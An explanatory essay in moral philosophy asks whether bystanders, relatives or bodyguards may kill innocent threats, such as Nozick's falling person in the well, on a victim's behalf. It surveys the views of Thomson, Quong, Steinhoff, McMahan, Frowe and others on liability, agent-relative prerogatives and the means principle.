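# Whether Third-Party Defenders Inherit a Victim's Permission to Harm Innocent Threats

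## What is the question, and which ideas does it rest on?

The ethics of defensive harm concerns injuring or killing people to stop a threat to oneself or someone else. Almost everyone except strict pacifists accepts that a victim may kill a would-be murderer when nothing less will stop him, and that a passer-by may do the same on the victim's behalf. There is less agreement when the person who poses the danger is innocent, such as a man whom the wind has blown off a roof or an attacker having a psychotic episode. Many philosophers think the victim may still kill to survive, and some of them base that permission on the extra weight that each person may give to their own life. A passer-by's own life is not in danger, so it is a separate and disputed question whether a passer-by, relative, bodyguard, police officer or protective machine may kill for the victim.

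The usual example comes from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Someone is falling down a deep well towards a victim at the bottom who cannot get out of the way. His body will break her fall, so she will live and he will die unless he vaporises her in mid-air with his ray gun. In Nozick's version, somebody threw her in. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021), the wind blows her in. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, in her own *Self-Defense* (1991), sees no moral difference between a villain's push and a gust of wind.

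It matters that the falling person would otherwise survive. If she were about to die anyway, the ray gun would shorten her life by only a moment, and even Jeff McMahan, who opposes most killing of innocent threats, allows in *Nonresponsible Killers* (2018) that such a case may be an exception. Nozick did not settle the case. He held that a ban on aggression does not rule out force against an innocent threat and that special principles must govern such force, but he did not say what those principles were. He also asked whether the innocent threat might then use force in return.

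In the third-party version of the case, a stranger at the top of the well has the only ray gun. The stranger knows neither of the two innocent people and will be safe whatever happens. One of them will die, and the stranger can decide which. The question is whether it is permissible for the stranger to fire. An excuse would not be enough, because it removes blame but leaves the act wrong.

Thomson holds that a third party may harm an innocent threat if the victim may. Larry Alexander (2013), in *Recipe for a Theory of Self-Defense*, allows a third party to use force on an innocent aggressor only when doing so is the lesser evil. He thinks that when the choice is between two innocent lives, an informed outsider has no more reason to save one than the other unless some further consideration favors one of them. The victim may have an excuse or a personal permission, but Alexander thinks the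 outsider cannot invoke it. According to McMahan (1994), in *Self-Defense and the Problem of the Innocent Attacker*, common sense clearly supports killing an innocent attacker on someone else's behalf only when the victim is close to the defender, as a spouse or child is.

### Rights, and what can justify harming someone

Killing the falling person needs a justification because people ordinarily have a right against harm, which is a claim on others not to injure or kill them without their consent. In one of Thomson's examples, a villain has sent a trolley down a track towards you, and you can turn it only onto a track where another man is standing. You may not turn it, because he has a right that you not kill him, and he keeps that right even though you would have to kill him to save yourself.

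Some people lack that right in the circumstances, and philosophers call them liable. Suppose a man is trying to murder a rival out of jealousy, and the rival can survive only by throwing a grenade at him. The attacker is liable to be killed. Lars Christie (2022), drawing on Jonathan Quong, lists four consequences of liability: harming a liable person does not wrong him, he has no right to fight back, third parties may step in against him, and nobody owes him compensation afterwards. As McMahan uses the term, a liable person is the one who should bear a harm if somebody must. This differs from deserving to suffer, because if the harm is avoidable there is no reason to inflict it on him.

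Under a lesser-evil justification, by contrast, the person harmed keeps the right not to be harmed, and the defender overrides it. Many people think an engineer may divert a runaway trolley away from five people and onto a side track where it will kill one workman. Because the workman's right still counts, a small net gain would not be enough to justify killing him, and many think that somebody owes his family compensation. The stranger at the well cannot appeal to this justification, since firing would kill one person to save one. The stranger would have a much better case if there were five victims at the bottom.

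The remaining idea is the prerogative, a permission to give one's own interests more weight than an impartial view would give them. Philosophers first used it to explain why morality does not demand enormous sacrifices, so that a woman may keep her leg even if losing it would save a stranger's life. Critics objected that if her interests count extra when she decides whether to rescue, it is hard to see why they should not also count extra when she decides whether to harm, and they took this as a reason to give up prerogatives. Several writers on self-defence, including Quong, instead accepted that prerogatives can also permit harm. Quong said in a Carnegie Council interview that the person at the bottom has "an agent-relative permission to infringe the rights of the falling threat".

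The word "infringe" matters because, on this view, the falling person still has her right. She has done nothing to lose it, so she is not liable, but the victim may override it because the life at stake is his. The worry is that such a permission will justify far too much. In another of Thomson's cases, villains starve a prisoner and then put a plump baby in his dungeon. He plainly may not eat the baby, however much extra weight he gives his own life. Anyone who relies on a prerogative therefore has to explain its limits.

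Liability and lesser evil are agent-neutral justifications, meaning that any suitably placed person may act on them. A prerogative is agent-relative. The victim can appeal to the fact that the life at stake is her own, but a stranger defending her cannot, so it is unclear whether the stranger may also harm the innocent threat.

Whatever the justification, a defender must also respect two limits. Necessity requires the defender to use the least harmful available way of stopping the threat. In this comparison, harm to liable people usually counts for less than harm to others. Proportionality forbids harm that is excessive relative to the good it achieves, so nobody may kill to avoid a slap. In the ray gun case, there is no less harmful way to stop the fall, and the harm on each side is a death.

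### Who poses the threat

A culpable attacker endangers someone by an act for which he is to blame. Thomson describes a driver who has long hated you and who steers his truck at you across a meadow, turning whenever you turn. If a villain had instead injected him with a drug that made him temporarily insane, he would be an innocent attacker, because he would not be responsible for driving at you. McMahan describes a case from war in which a child of about twelve, whose captors have abducted, brutalised, deceived and drugged him, will kill a soldier unless the soldier kills him.

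A falling person does not act. Falling people and innocent attackers are both innocent threats in the broad sense, though some writers, including Thomson, reserve that label for people who do not act. The two can arguably be treated together. In his 1994 article, McMahan compared a man blown off a roof by a sudden gust with a man who throws himself off one under irresistible hypnosis. Each will crush a passer-by unless she deflects him with her pitchfork, which will kill him. In both cases, forces wholly beyond the man's control bring him down, so McMahan presumed that any justification for deflecting one would also apply to the other.

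Innocence in this sense requires slightly more than being free of blame. A careful driver whose well-kept car goes out of control and heads for a pedestrian is not culpable, but she chose to drive knowing that driving carries some risk. McMahan has argued that this much responsibility makes her liable, which others find very harsh. Whoever is right about the driver, the falling person made no comparable choice.

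An innocent obstructor endangers the victim by being in the way. For example, you are fleeing a murderer, and your only escape is across a narrow, wobbly bridge with a hiker on it, who will fall to her death if you shake her off. Thomson counted people in this position as bystanders. Helen Frowe, whose work McMahan discusses at length, disagrees. She argues that someone who blocked the bridge out of malice would clearly be contributing to the danger, and that the innocent hiker plays the same causal role. McMahan replies that this is a dispute about words. Frowe agrees with him that you may not kill the hiker to save only yourself, so she needs to show why killing the falling person should be any easier to justify.

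A bystander is neither the victim nor a threat. Bystanders have two easily confused roles in these arguments. Some are people the victim might sacrifice, for instance by grabbing one as a shield against gunfire. It is widely agreed that the victim may not do this to save a single life. Others are people who might help the victim, like the stranger with the ray gun. The more closely the falling person resembles a bystander grabbed as a shield, the harder it is to defend the victim's shot, let alone the stranger's.

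### Culpable attackers

Suppose the hostile driver is bearing down on you and only a third party has an antitank gun. Hardly anyone doubts that the third party may use it. The driver has lost his right not to be killed, and anyone can act on that fact. McMahan explains this as a matter of justice. When one person's wrongdoing has made it inevitable that somebody will suffer, it is fairer for the wrongdoer to suffer than for an innocent person to. This reason is impartial, so it applies to the third party as well as to you. You also have personal reasons to want the driver stopped, but the third party's permission doesn't depend on them.

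The remaining disagreement is mostly about consent. Thomson thinks that outsiders should sometimes leave people to fight their own battles, though not when a life is at stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Cécile Fabre with the view that only the victim has the right to use force at first, and that a helper needs the victim to transfer it. Others hold only that a victim can refuse help. These positions differ because a victim can refuse help without being the source of the helper's permission, just as a patient can refuse an operation without being the source of the surgeon's licence to operate.

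Whether the stranger may fire is harder to settle in the well case. If the falling person is liable, as Thomson believes, then the stranger may fire for the same kind of reason that the man with the antitank gun may. If she is not liable and the victim's permission rests on a prerogative, the stranger needs a different justification.

### Three meanings of "inherit"

Saying that a defender inherits the victim's permission can mean that the defender has an independent permission to do the same thing, which is Thomson's position. She argues that the victim may kill the falling person because of the "entirely impersonal fact" that the falling person will otherwise violate the victim's right not to be killed, and a stranger can act on that fact as well as the victim can. "Inherit" is a loose word for this, since no permission passes from the victim to the defender.

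It can also mean that a relationship creates the permission. If the victim's mother is at the top of the well, she may be entitled to give her son's life extra weight because he is her son, just as he may because the life is his own. The permission would then be hers, and she would have it whether or not he had asked for her help.

Inheritance can also mean that the victim passes the permission on, by shouting to the stranger to shoot or by having hired a bodyguard in advance. Only this sense is close to the ordinary meaning of inheritance. One proposed mechanism, vesting, would let the victim extend his prerogative to another person's conduct while keeping it himself.

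Small changes to the case separate these claims. If the victim is unconscious and has never met the stranger, an independent permission would still cover the shot. A permission based on a relationship would not, and neither would a transferred one, because the victim has authorised nobody. If his mother holds the gun instead, their relationship might be enough to permit the shot even though he is unconscious. If he is awake and begs the stranger to fire, a transferred permission would cover the shot only if his plea can change what the stranger may do to the innocent threat, who has agreed to nothing.

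The falling person may have helpers too. If the victim's permission is a prerogative, she has one of her own, and she may use force against him to stop him from vaporising her. If he can pass his permission to a stranger, she can presumably pass hers to another. Two strangers could then stand at the top of the well with equally good permissions, one aiming at the falling person and the other trying to stop the first.

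## Why might a victim be permitted to kill an innocent threat?

Consequentialists think people must always do whatever makes things go best. Muñoz's *From Rights to Prerogatives* describes two exceptions that their opponents defend. Restrictions forbid people to harm others to bring about a better outcome, so you may not throw a man in front of a runaway trolley to save five trapped workers. Prerogatives permit people not to harm themselves even when doing so would bring about a better outcome, so the man does not have to jump in front of the trolley.

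Samuel Scheffler used prerogatives in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982, revised 1994) to explain why people don't always have to promote the best outcome. Suppose that losing a leg is a quarter as bad as losing a life, and that a woman's prerogative lets her give her own interests six times their impartial weight. Losing her leg then counts as one and a half times as bad as a stranger's death, so she may keep it instead of giving it up to save a stranger.

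In *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?*, a review of Scheffler's book, Shelly Kagan insists that any limit on the duty to do good must fit with its defenders' other moral beliefs. Applied to these figures, his objection to prerogatives is that if the woman's leg counts for one and a half lives when she decides whether to rescue the stranger, it should count for just as much when she can save it only by killing him. She would then be permitted to kill him.

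The obvious reply is that killing someone is worse than failing to save him. Suppose it is four times worse. Her leg no longer outweighs the stranger's life, but her own life counts for six, so she may still kill one innocent person to stay alive. An outsider who gives nobody extra weight may kill one person to save five, but not to save one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the general point that the special wrongness of causing harm makes killing harder to justify, but prerogatives remain relevant to it. If killing were seven times worse, however, the woman could not kill even to save her life. Kagan's argument therefore shows that prerogatives may bear on killing, but not that they are ever strong enough to permit it.

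Some writers on self-defence nevertheless think that a prerogative, meaning a permission to give one's own interests extra weight, can justify killing. Levine and Davis took this view in 1984, and Davis also asked what it meant for third parties. Cécile Fabre, Jonathan Quong and Seth Lazar later defended versions of it, and Lazar ties the extra weight to duties owed to loved ones.

### Quong's argument

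Quong set out his view in a 2009 article, added an argument in 2016 and built both into a wider theory in *The Morality of Defensive Force* (2020). In Public Ethics Radio's *Jon Quong on Self-Defense* (2012), he points out that the falling person does nothing and might even be unconscious. A falling boulder cannot violate anyone's rights, and Quong thinks an unconscious person falling off a cliff cannot either. He therefore rejects Thomson's explanation and holds that the falling person keeps her right not to be killed.

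Quong then appeals to the victim's prerogative, but he concedes that saving a single life, even your own, does not seem important enough to justify infringing somebody's right not to be killed (quoted in Uwe Steinhoff, *Justifying Defense against Non-Responsible Threats and Justified Aggressors*, 2014).

To weaken that conviction, Quong imagines a runaway trolley heading for your trapped child. You can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill a trapped man. Quong thinks you may do so, although the man has forfeited no rights and diverting the trolley saves only one life while ending another. If he is right, it is sometimes permissible to kill one innocent person to save another.

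Steinhoff agrees about the child but denies that the case helps the victim in the well. Parents have a duty to protect their children. A parent who secretly wanted the child dead for an inheritance would still have that duty, so the value the parent places on the child cannot be what permits the diversion. Nobody has a comparable duty to himself. Steinhoff also points out that diverting a trolley redirects an existing danger, whereas firing a ray gun creates a new one. The point about parental duty is the stronger objection. If you take the child's place on the track, you are in Thomson's trolley case, and Thomson thinks that you may not turn the trolley onto the other man. Anyone who shares her reaction will think that the permission to divert the trolley does not extend to saving your own life.

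In the 2016 article, Quong starts from another of Thomson's cases. Music lovers have connected your circulatory system to that of an unconscious violinist with a fatal kidney ailment. He will die if you unplug yourself within nine months. Almost everyone agrees that you may unplug yourself, even though the violinist has done nothing to forfeit his rights and nine months of inconvenience is a much smaller loss than a death. Quong thinks this is partly because you have a limited agent-relative permission to let serious harm come to people who are not liable to it.

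Steinhoff (2016), in *Quong on Agent-Relative Prerogatives to Do Harm*, replies that the violinist never had a right to stay connected, so unplugging him infringes no right even though he has forfeited none. He adds that no Western legal system would let the violinist's dependants sue you for wrongful death. This seems correct. But a right not to be vaporised is much easier to believe in than a right to go on using somebody else's kidneys, so we can learn little from the permission to unplug the violinist about whether the victim may override the falling person's right.

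Because both examples are in doubt, Quong's account draws much of its support from the cases it can explain. It allows a pedestrian to defend herself against the careful driver whose car has gone out of control, without implying that the driver has lost his rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a man whose phone a terrorist has secretly rigged so that his next call will set off a bomb and kill somebody. Hardly anyone would call him liable for making the call, but a prerogative could still permit the person near the bomb to stop him.

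Christie, in *Mortal Mistakes* (2022), discusses a case that distinguishes relying on a prerogative from treating someone as liable. The innocent twin of an escaped serial killer knocks at the door of a remote house, and the resident, whom the authorities have warned about the killer, lunges at him with a knife. Quong holds that the resident is liable to defensive harm, because her evidence would justify the attack only if the twin had lost a right that he still has. But Quong grants that she would not be liable if her evidence had instead wrongly suggested that someone had drugged the visitor and that he was about to attack her without being responsible for it. She would then be relying on a prerogative, which she could do while accepting that the man still had a right not to be killed.

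### Whom the victim may not kill

Quong borrows a distinction from the philosopher Warren Quinn to explain why the victim's prerogative does not also let him grab a passer-by as a shield against gunfire. Harm is eliminative when it removes someone whose presence is the problem, and opportunistic when the person who inflicts it benefits from the other's presence. The victim in the well would be safe if the falling person were not there, so by vaporising her he keeps only what he would have had without her. By contrast, a man who uses a passer-by as a shield gains protection that he would lack if the passer-by were not there. Quong thinks opportunistic harm is so much worse that the prerogative does not extend to it.

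In the 2020 book, this becomes the means principle, which Jonathan Parry quotes in *The Scope of the Means Principle* along with a test for applying it. Under this principle, it is wrong to harm someone in pursuit of an aim if doing so uses their body, or anything else to which they have a rightful prior claim, unless they have consented to the harm or have a duty to bear it. The test is whether the act could still succeed if the person and their rightful property were absent. If it could not, the act uses them.

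Whether a victim may kill an innocent person to save himself depends on whether he would be safe if that person were absent. A victim at the bottom of a well may shoot someone falling towards him, because without that person he would be safe. A man may not grab a passer-by to shield himself from a bullet, because without her the bullet would hit him. Nor may a starving prisoner eat a baby in his dungeon, however much weight he may give his own life, because without the baby he would have nothing to eat.

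The hiker on the narrow bridge is a harder case. If her body alone vanished, you could run across and escape your murderer, which suggests that shaking her off would merely eliminate an obstacle. But the principle also protects things to which a person has a prior claim, and Quong takes these to include the space the person occupies. If the hiker's stretch of the bridge vanished with her, you could not get across, so you would be using something of hers and may not shake her off. The victim in the well is already standing where he needs to be, so he doesn't need any space that belongs to the falling person.

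Most people want this verdict, but it depends on who has a claim to the bridge. If the bridge is yours and the hiker has strayed onto it in fog, she may have no prior claim to the spot where she stands, and it is unclear whether the principle still protects her. Yet few people would think that this makes her death easier to justify.

### The falling person may shoot back

The falling person has a prerogative too, so if she has her own ray gun and sees the victim taking aim, she may fire first. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes their permissions as symmetrical.

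The symmetry is clearest if the well has a soft floor and the falling woman would survive the landing with or without the victim. Without him, nobody would be aiming at her, so by killing him she would keep only what she would have had anyway. In Nozick's original version, however, the victim's body breaks her fall, and without him she might hit the bottom and die. Quong's test then seems to imply that she would be using him as a cushion if she shot him in order to land on him safely. Whether she may fire back could therefore depend on whether she would survive the fall without him.

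Even where the symmetry holds, the victim's permission is weaker than it would be against a murderer. A murderer has a duty to stop and no right to resist, whereas the falling person has no duty to hold still while the victim takes aim. Philosophers often describe this difference in terms from the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld. Steinhoff explains in *Self-Defense as Claim Right, Liberty, and Act-Specific Agent-Relative Prerogative* that a claim-right to do something gives other people a duty not to interfere. If you have only a liberty to do it, you have no duty to refrain, but other people may still be free to stop you. For example, two people who spot the same coin on the pavement each have a liberty to pick it up, and neither has to step aside for the other.

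Quong's victim is free to act in much the same way, but he lacks a liberty against the falling person in the strict sense, which would mean that he owed her no duty not to kill her. Quong thinks the victim does owe her this duty, because she still has her right not to be killed. The victim's reasons for firing outweigh the duty without cancelling it, so Quong holds that the victim would owe compensation for her death. All things considered, the victim is permitted to fire, but he has no claim that she submit.

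Steinhoff explains the symmetry differently. He argues that people have a duty not to pose unjust threats, and that a person can have a duty without being able to fulfil it. A publisher that goes bankrupt can lose the exclusive right to print a book, even if it did not choose to go bankrupt. Similarly, the falling person cannot fulfil her duty to the man below, and this failure releases him from his duty to her. Their claims to life cannot both hold, so Steinhoff concludes that each loses the claim and keeps only the liberty. On this view both are liable, and whoever fires first infringes nobody's right.

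Whether the victim owes compensation should help decide between the two accounts. As far as Steinhoff can see, no Western legal system makes a person who kills an innocent aggressor in necessary and proportionate self-defence compensate the aggressor's family. This is some evidence against Quong, although lawmakers might have practical reasons for not making survivors pay. Steinhoff also imagines a case in which the victim and the falling person injure each other's arms equally badly. He says that neither would owe the other anything, and concludes that neither infringed a right. This argument is weaker, because each might owe the other the same amount, so that the debts cancel out. In that case, if one of them forgave the other's debt, he would still have to pay his own.

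Steinhoff still relies on prerogatives. He argues that the absence of a right cannot by itself justify killing, since even if a cat has no right to life, it does not follow that anyone may kill it. In his view, defence is justified because defenders may give especially great weight to their interest in defending themselves. Quong thinks that this weight can override a right that the falling person still has, whereas Steinhoff thinks that it can justify killing her only because she has already lost the right.

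Symmetrical permissions can also set innocent people against others who are acting rightly. In *Self-Defense Against Justified Threateners* (2014), McMahan describes five airmen on a bombing mission that will save 100 civilians. The explosion will also hurl debris onto a village in a neutral country and kill the five people who live there. The villagers could shoot down the plane with an anti-aircraft weapon, but this would not be the lesser evil, because it would kill as many people as it saved and leave the 100 civilians to die. McMahan thinks the villagers could therefore be justified only if the airmen are liable or the villagers have an agent-relative permission to defend themselves.

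Quong accepts the permission, holding that a bomber and a civilian may each infringe the other's rights in self-defence. Most people with whom McMahan has discussed the villagers' case think the villagers may shoot, and he once defended that view. He now believes that the balance of reasons is against it, though he does not claim that his arguments are decisive. The case is awkward for anyone who rejects prerogatives but thinks the villagers may fire, because they would have to show that the airmen became liable by acting justifiably.

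### Does the account permit too much?

The means principle deals with the baby and the human shield because in both cases someone profits from another person's presence. Steinhoff argues that killing someone merely to get them out of the way can also be murder. In the 2009 article, Quong allowed people to infringe another person's rights to defend something of their own, if the harm was proportionate and they could have kept the thing had that person and all that person's property been absent. Steinhoff imagines a patient, Benita, who has bought the only available dose of a drug she needs by the next day. The hospital mistakenly believes that the dose belongs to Carl, an unconscious patient who needs it just as badly. If Carl dies in time, the doctors will give it to Benita, so she suffocates him with a cushion.

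Benita would have kept her drug if Carl had not been there, and a life is at stake on each side, so Quong's principle seems to permit what she does. Almost nobody else would permit it. In another of Steinhoff's cases, a thief is running off with the oxygen tank that Benita needs to survive, and he will escape with it if he reaches an approaching taxi. She cannot shoot the thief, so she shoots the taxi driver. In a third case, a tiger is chasing two men towards a boat that can save only one of them, and the slower man shoots the faster one in the back.

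A defender of Quong might say that the faster man has the better claim to the boat, so the slower man would be using something that belonged to the faster man. That answer doesn't work for Carl, because the drug is Benita's, or for the taxi driver, because removing his taxi would only help her. Quong could limit the permission to people whose own bodies or actions pose the danger. But he would then need a reason for the limit other than the means principle, and it is hard to find one that doesn't assume that killing innocent threats is easier to justify than killing innocent bystanders.

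Steinhoff also describes a human shield whom the 2009 wording fails to protect. Brian can kill you only with Robert's revolver, and you grab Robert to stop the bullet. If Robert and everything he owns were absent, Brian would have no gun and you would survive, so the test implies that you are not using Robert. This problem looks easier to fix, because the means principle forbids using a person's body or their property, and Quong could run the test separately for each. If only Robert's body were absent, Brian would still have the revolver and you would die, so the test would imply that you are using Robert.

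The limits also leave some bystanders unprotected. If you may kill the man on the side track to save your child, Quong's reasoning suggests that you may also kill him to save yourself, although he threatens nobody. The Stanford Encyclopedia concludes that the extra principles proposed by Quong and Lazar still give revisionary verdicts in many cases. Every account of innocent threats conflicts with somebody's intuitions, so such verdicts don't refute an account, but they do weaken one whose main support is that it fits our intuitions.

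Parry's objections concern the means principle, which is needed to limit the prerogative. One draws on a case by Ketan Ramakrishnan in which Waldo has enough medicine to cure either five patients or Archibald, who has a worse strain of the same virus. Waldo can enter the five patients' room only because Archibald's legs are holding the door open. It seems permissible for Waldo to save the five, but he could not have reached them without Archibald, so the means principle appears to forbid it. Quong replies that Waldo does not harm Archibald but only fails to save him, and that the principle covers a failure to save someone only when that person has an independent right to be rescued or to the resources needed. Archibald has neither right.

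Parry objects that this reply excuses too much. In his counterexample, a trolley is about to paralyse five people, and Billy is sliding on ice into its path. Sarah could easily catch Billy, but she lets him slide so that his body will slow the trolley. Parry thinks she clearly uses him wrongly. Yet if Sarah had to choose between stopping a trolley that threatened five people and another that threatened one, the needs of the five would extinguish the one person's right to rescue. If the needs of five people can extinguish Billy's right too, he has no independent right to rescue. Letting him slide is wrong because Sarah would be using him. Quong cannot appeal to that fact to establish Billy's right, because he must establish the right before he can show that the means principle applies.

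In another variation, Sarah would lose an arm by catching Billy. She is willing to do so until she notices the five people and realises that his body could save them. Because she would lose an arm, she would have been entitled to refuse, but Parry thinks that she still acts wrongly when she holds back in order to use Billy. If Parry is right, whether one person uses another can depend on intentions, which play no part in Quong's test.

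None of this shows that the victim is forbidden to kill the falling person, but it makes it harder to treat rights as settled before asking who is using whom, and the hiker's protection depends on that sort of prior claim. Parry wrote for a symposium on Quong's book, and in 2023 Quong published a synopsis of the book's main claims with replies to Christie, Lisa Hecht and Parry.

Helen Frowe rejects the prerogative altogether. In an interview with Daniel Rhodes, *Self Defense, Necessary Force and the Ethics of Modern Warfare*, she agrees with Quong that prerogatives, if people had them, would weigh against duties not to harm as well as duties to save. But she thinks the arguments for letting them justify harm fail, and she takes this as a reason to doubt that they justify failures to save. This is Kagan's argument in reverse, and the problems with Quong's trolley and violinist cases lend it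 some support. Someone equally certain that the victim may fire and that the falling person keeps her right could still resist Frowe's argument by treating the well case itself as the example Quong needs.

Frowe also has to explain why people may refuse large sacrifices, since that was the original reason for believing in prerogatives. She understands a duty to rescue as a duty to make yourself useful to others, and there are limits to how much you must sacrifice to be useful. If Alice is about to lose both legs and Ben one, you should normally save Alice. But if you can save either Alice's two legs or one of your own, you may save your own. This is because Alice has no claim that you give up a leg to be useful to her, not because your leg counts for more. Frowe's *Help!* (2026) develops this into an agent-neutral account of rescue.

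Her account explains what people may decline to do for others, but that is not enough to permit the man in the well to vaporise someone. If prerogatives do not exist and he may still fire, a stranger must be able to use the same justification.

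## What if everyone has the permission, or no one does?

The best-known justification that a victim and a stranger could share is Thomson's. She rejects the simpler rule that you may kill anyone who will otherwise kill you. Suppose the hostile driver in the meadow has his own antitank gun. Once you aim at him, you will kill him unless he kills you, so that rule would let him shoot you in self-defence. Thomson thinks he obviously may not, because you still have a right that he not kill you, and he lost his right against you when he drove at you.

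### Violating a right by falling

Thomson applies the same reasoning to the falling person. Other things being equal, everyone has a right not to be killed by others. The man at the bottom of the well has done nothing to lose this right, and the falling person will violate it by killing him unless he kills her. Thomson concludes that she has no right not to be killed by him, and that he may therefore fire.

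The disputed step is the claim that someone can violate a right just by falling. Thomson first argues that a person can violate a right without being at fault, using the driver whom a villain has drugged. He is not at liberty to run you down, so you have a claim that he not do so. If he does, he infringes that claim, even though the drug completely excuses him. Thomson thinks a person can also violate a right without acting. She points out that if a piano fell off a roof onto a man, we could truly say that it killed him, even though pianos commit no acts of aggression. This helps to show that the falling person will kill the victim, but not that she will violate his right, since the piano violates nobody's rights.

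Thomson finds support for her account even among people who deny that the falling person will violate a right. If they conclude that killing the falling person is therefore at best excusable, they agree that the permission depends on the violation. Quong also denies that there will be a violation, but he doesn't conclude that the killing is at best excusable.

On Thomson's account, the stranger may fire too, though he may also do nothing. The falling person may not shoot back, because the victim's shot violates no right of hers. The account also explains why nobody may kill to save a hat. The right not to be killed is much more stringent than the right to keep one's hat, so only a threat to the more stringent right can justify killing.

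The standard objection to Thomson is that a falling stone, like the falling person, has no right to kill anyone. If lacking that right were enough to create a duty not to kill, a stone that crushed somebody would violate a duty, which is absurd. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that Thomson can restrict her claim to moral agents. Anyone who thinks the falling person has a right not to be killed presumably already regards her as a moral agent, and people can fail in their duties without acting. If you promise to meet a friend for lunch and forget, you break your promise, even though you neither chose to forget nor could control it.

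This reply deals with the stone but works less well for the falling person. Forgetting the lunch may count as a failure because you could have written it in a diary, whereas the falling person had no similar chance to take precautions.

The innocent obstructor is a harder case for Thomson. Someone who maliciously blocks your escape seems liable to defensive force. Frowe argues that an innocent obstructor plays the same causal role. If that is right, and if violating a right requires neither fault nor agency, then the innocent obstructor should be liable too. But Thomson says you may not topple him off the bridge.

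Thomson cannot easily appeal to the obstructor's malice, because in the same article she argues that neither fault nor intention affects whether an act is permissible. In one of her examples, a man gives his dying wife the only cure, believing it is poison. He may give it to her, however wicked his intention. Thomson could say instead that the malicious obstructor is liable because he could step aside and refuses to. But then it would matter whether a person can avoid endangering someone, and the falling person cannot.

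### Must the falling person bear the cost?

Suppose the falling woman could steer herself away from the man below. Frances Kamm argues that she would have to do so even at considerable sacrifice to herself, and that a passer-by would not have to sacrifice as much to prevent the collision. Kamm's explanation is that a person whose body threatens another is "in an inappropriate relation to the other person". In *The Ends of Harm* (2011), Victor Tadros explained the duty by saying that we are our bodies, and so are responsible for what they do even when we do not control them.

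Frowe's *Defensive Killing* (2014) uses this duty to justify killing. She argues that people must bear more harm to avoid killing someone directly than to avoid endangering them in other ways, and that the victim or a third party may enforce this duty by imposing that harm. But like Kamm, she does not think that a person who unintentionally falls on someone must give up her life. The duty therefore justifies only part of the harm of killing her, and Frowe justifies the rest as the lesser evil.

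Suppose, for illustration, that death counts as 100 units of harm and the falling person has a duty to bear 80 of them. Only the other 20 need a further justification, and preventing a harm of 100 justifies inflicting them. An innocent hiker on a bridge does not threaten to kill anyone directly, so her duty is smaller. If it covers only 10 units, the remaining 90 are too many to count as the lesser evil, and you may not shake her off the bridge.

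McMahan doubts that the falling person has any such duty. People cannot have a duty to do what they cannot do, and she cannot avoid landing on the victim. If she could steer away and refused, she would be responsible for the danger, and nobody would need a special theory of innocent threats to explain why the victim may stop her.

McMahan also doubts that the duty would be larger than a passer-by's. In one of his cases, a villain plans to drop McMahan's unconscious body on an innocent person, who will die. If McMahan makes a substantial sacrifice, the villain will instead drop a stranger's unconscious body on a different innocent person. McMahan feels some inclination to make the sacrifice, but he attributes this to squeamishness. He compares it to the relief a student felt when the family dog died on the way to the vet to be put down. The comparison is persuasive about this case, but one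 innocent person would die whether or not McMahan made the sacrifice. Someone could agree that he need not make it and still think that he would have to sacrifice more to stop his own body from killing someone than to stop another person's body from doing so.

McMahan tests that claim separately by imagining that surgeons have temporarily removed his brain and that the villain is about to drop his brainless body on someone. He again feels slightly inclined to bear a greater burden than he would if the body were a stranger's, and again he distrusts this inclination. If he is right, the falling person's duty might cover 10 units instead of 80, and Frowe's justification would fail for her as it does for the hiker.

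Frowe also believes that people must act on lesser-evil justifications, at least when this requires no sacrifice from them. McMahan points out that the stranger with the ray gun would then have a duty to kill the falling person, which he finds seriously counterintuitive. This is a problem for Frowe, but others could accept her justification for killing without accepting the duty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, most philosophers who have considered the question think that people may decline to kill one person even when the killing would save several.

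It is also unclear why the falling person is not permitted to shoot back. Once the victim takes aim, he is about to inflict lethal harm on an innocent person's body, just as she is. Frowe can answer that the victim is acting permissibly, but McMahan thinks the only relevant difference on Frowe's view is that the falling person became a threat first. Kamm accepts that being first matters. McMahan replies that the falling person is no more responsible for being first than she is for falling.

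Tadros has since changed his mind and now thinks it is generally wrong to kill such people. Wellman (2023) examines this change in *Tadros on Non-Responsible Threats*.

Alec Walen treats rights as the result of weighing competing claims, and his account does not require the falling person to have a duty. He thinks an innocent threat has a weaker claim not to be killed than a bystander has. If the victim's claim outweighs the threat's, a stranger should be able to act on that difference too. The difficulty is explaining why the threat's claim is weaker. If it is weaker because other people would be better off without her there, the hiker's claim is weak too, since you could escape across the bridge if the hiker were not on it.

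### Is a falling person like a bystander?

In 1994 Michael Otsuka and McMahan independently argued that neither victims nor third parties may normally kill a person who is not responsible for the danger she poses. Killing an innocent bystander to save one life is normally wrong, and they saw no morally significant difference between a bystander and someone who is not responsible for the threat she poses. Otsuka counts people as responsible for a threat if they are of sound mind, in control of their actions and aware of the danger. The falling person is not in control, so she is no more responsible than somebody watching from the top of the well.

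If killing a threat and killing a bystander are morally equivalent, someone who is sure that the victim may kill the falling person could infer that the victim may kill a bystander too. Otsuka states this objection himself, in a passage quoted in *Libertarianism without inequality (4)* (2003), a Crooked Timber blog post about his book of that name. Hardly anyone would accept that conclusion, but the equivalence alone does not show whether to give up the permission to kill the threat or the prohibition on killing the bystander. McMahan is drawn to the view that the victim may fire, but he thinks this is because people mistakenly confuse permission with excuse and generalise from the much more common cases in which the attacker is culpable.

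Frowe denies the equivalence because vaporising the falling person, unlike using a bystander as a shield, exploits nobody. McMahan agrees that exploiting people is worse, so he and Otsuka now rely on cases without exploitation. In Otsuka's case, a train is coming and the only refuge is a tiny alcove with someone already in it. You may not crush her or throw her out. In McMahan's case, a murderer is aiming at you from behind an innocent woman, and your gun is too weak to shoot through her. You can hit him only if you first shoot her out of the way. Her presence doesn't help you, but you still may not kill her. Since Frowe accepts verdicts like these, her argument depends on the falling person's special duty.

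Frowe also offers her own cases. If the well is wide enough, the victim may surely step aside and let the falling person hit the ground. He may also stay under a shield, or keep holding a flagpole upright although the falling person will land on it. Frowe sees no morally important difference between these acts and firing the ray gun. McMahan replies that in each case the victim only refuses to serve as a cushion and so lets the falling person die, whereas with the ray gun he would kill her. If she had thrown herself at him out of malice without noticing the flagpole, we would say that she had accidentally killed herself. Anyone who thinks killing is harder to justify than letting die therefore has a good reason not to conclude that the victim may fire because he may step aside.

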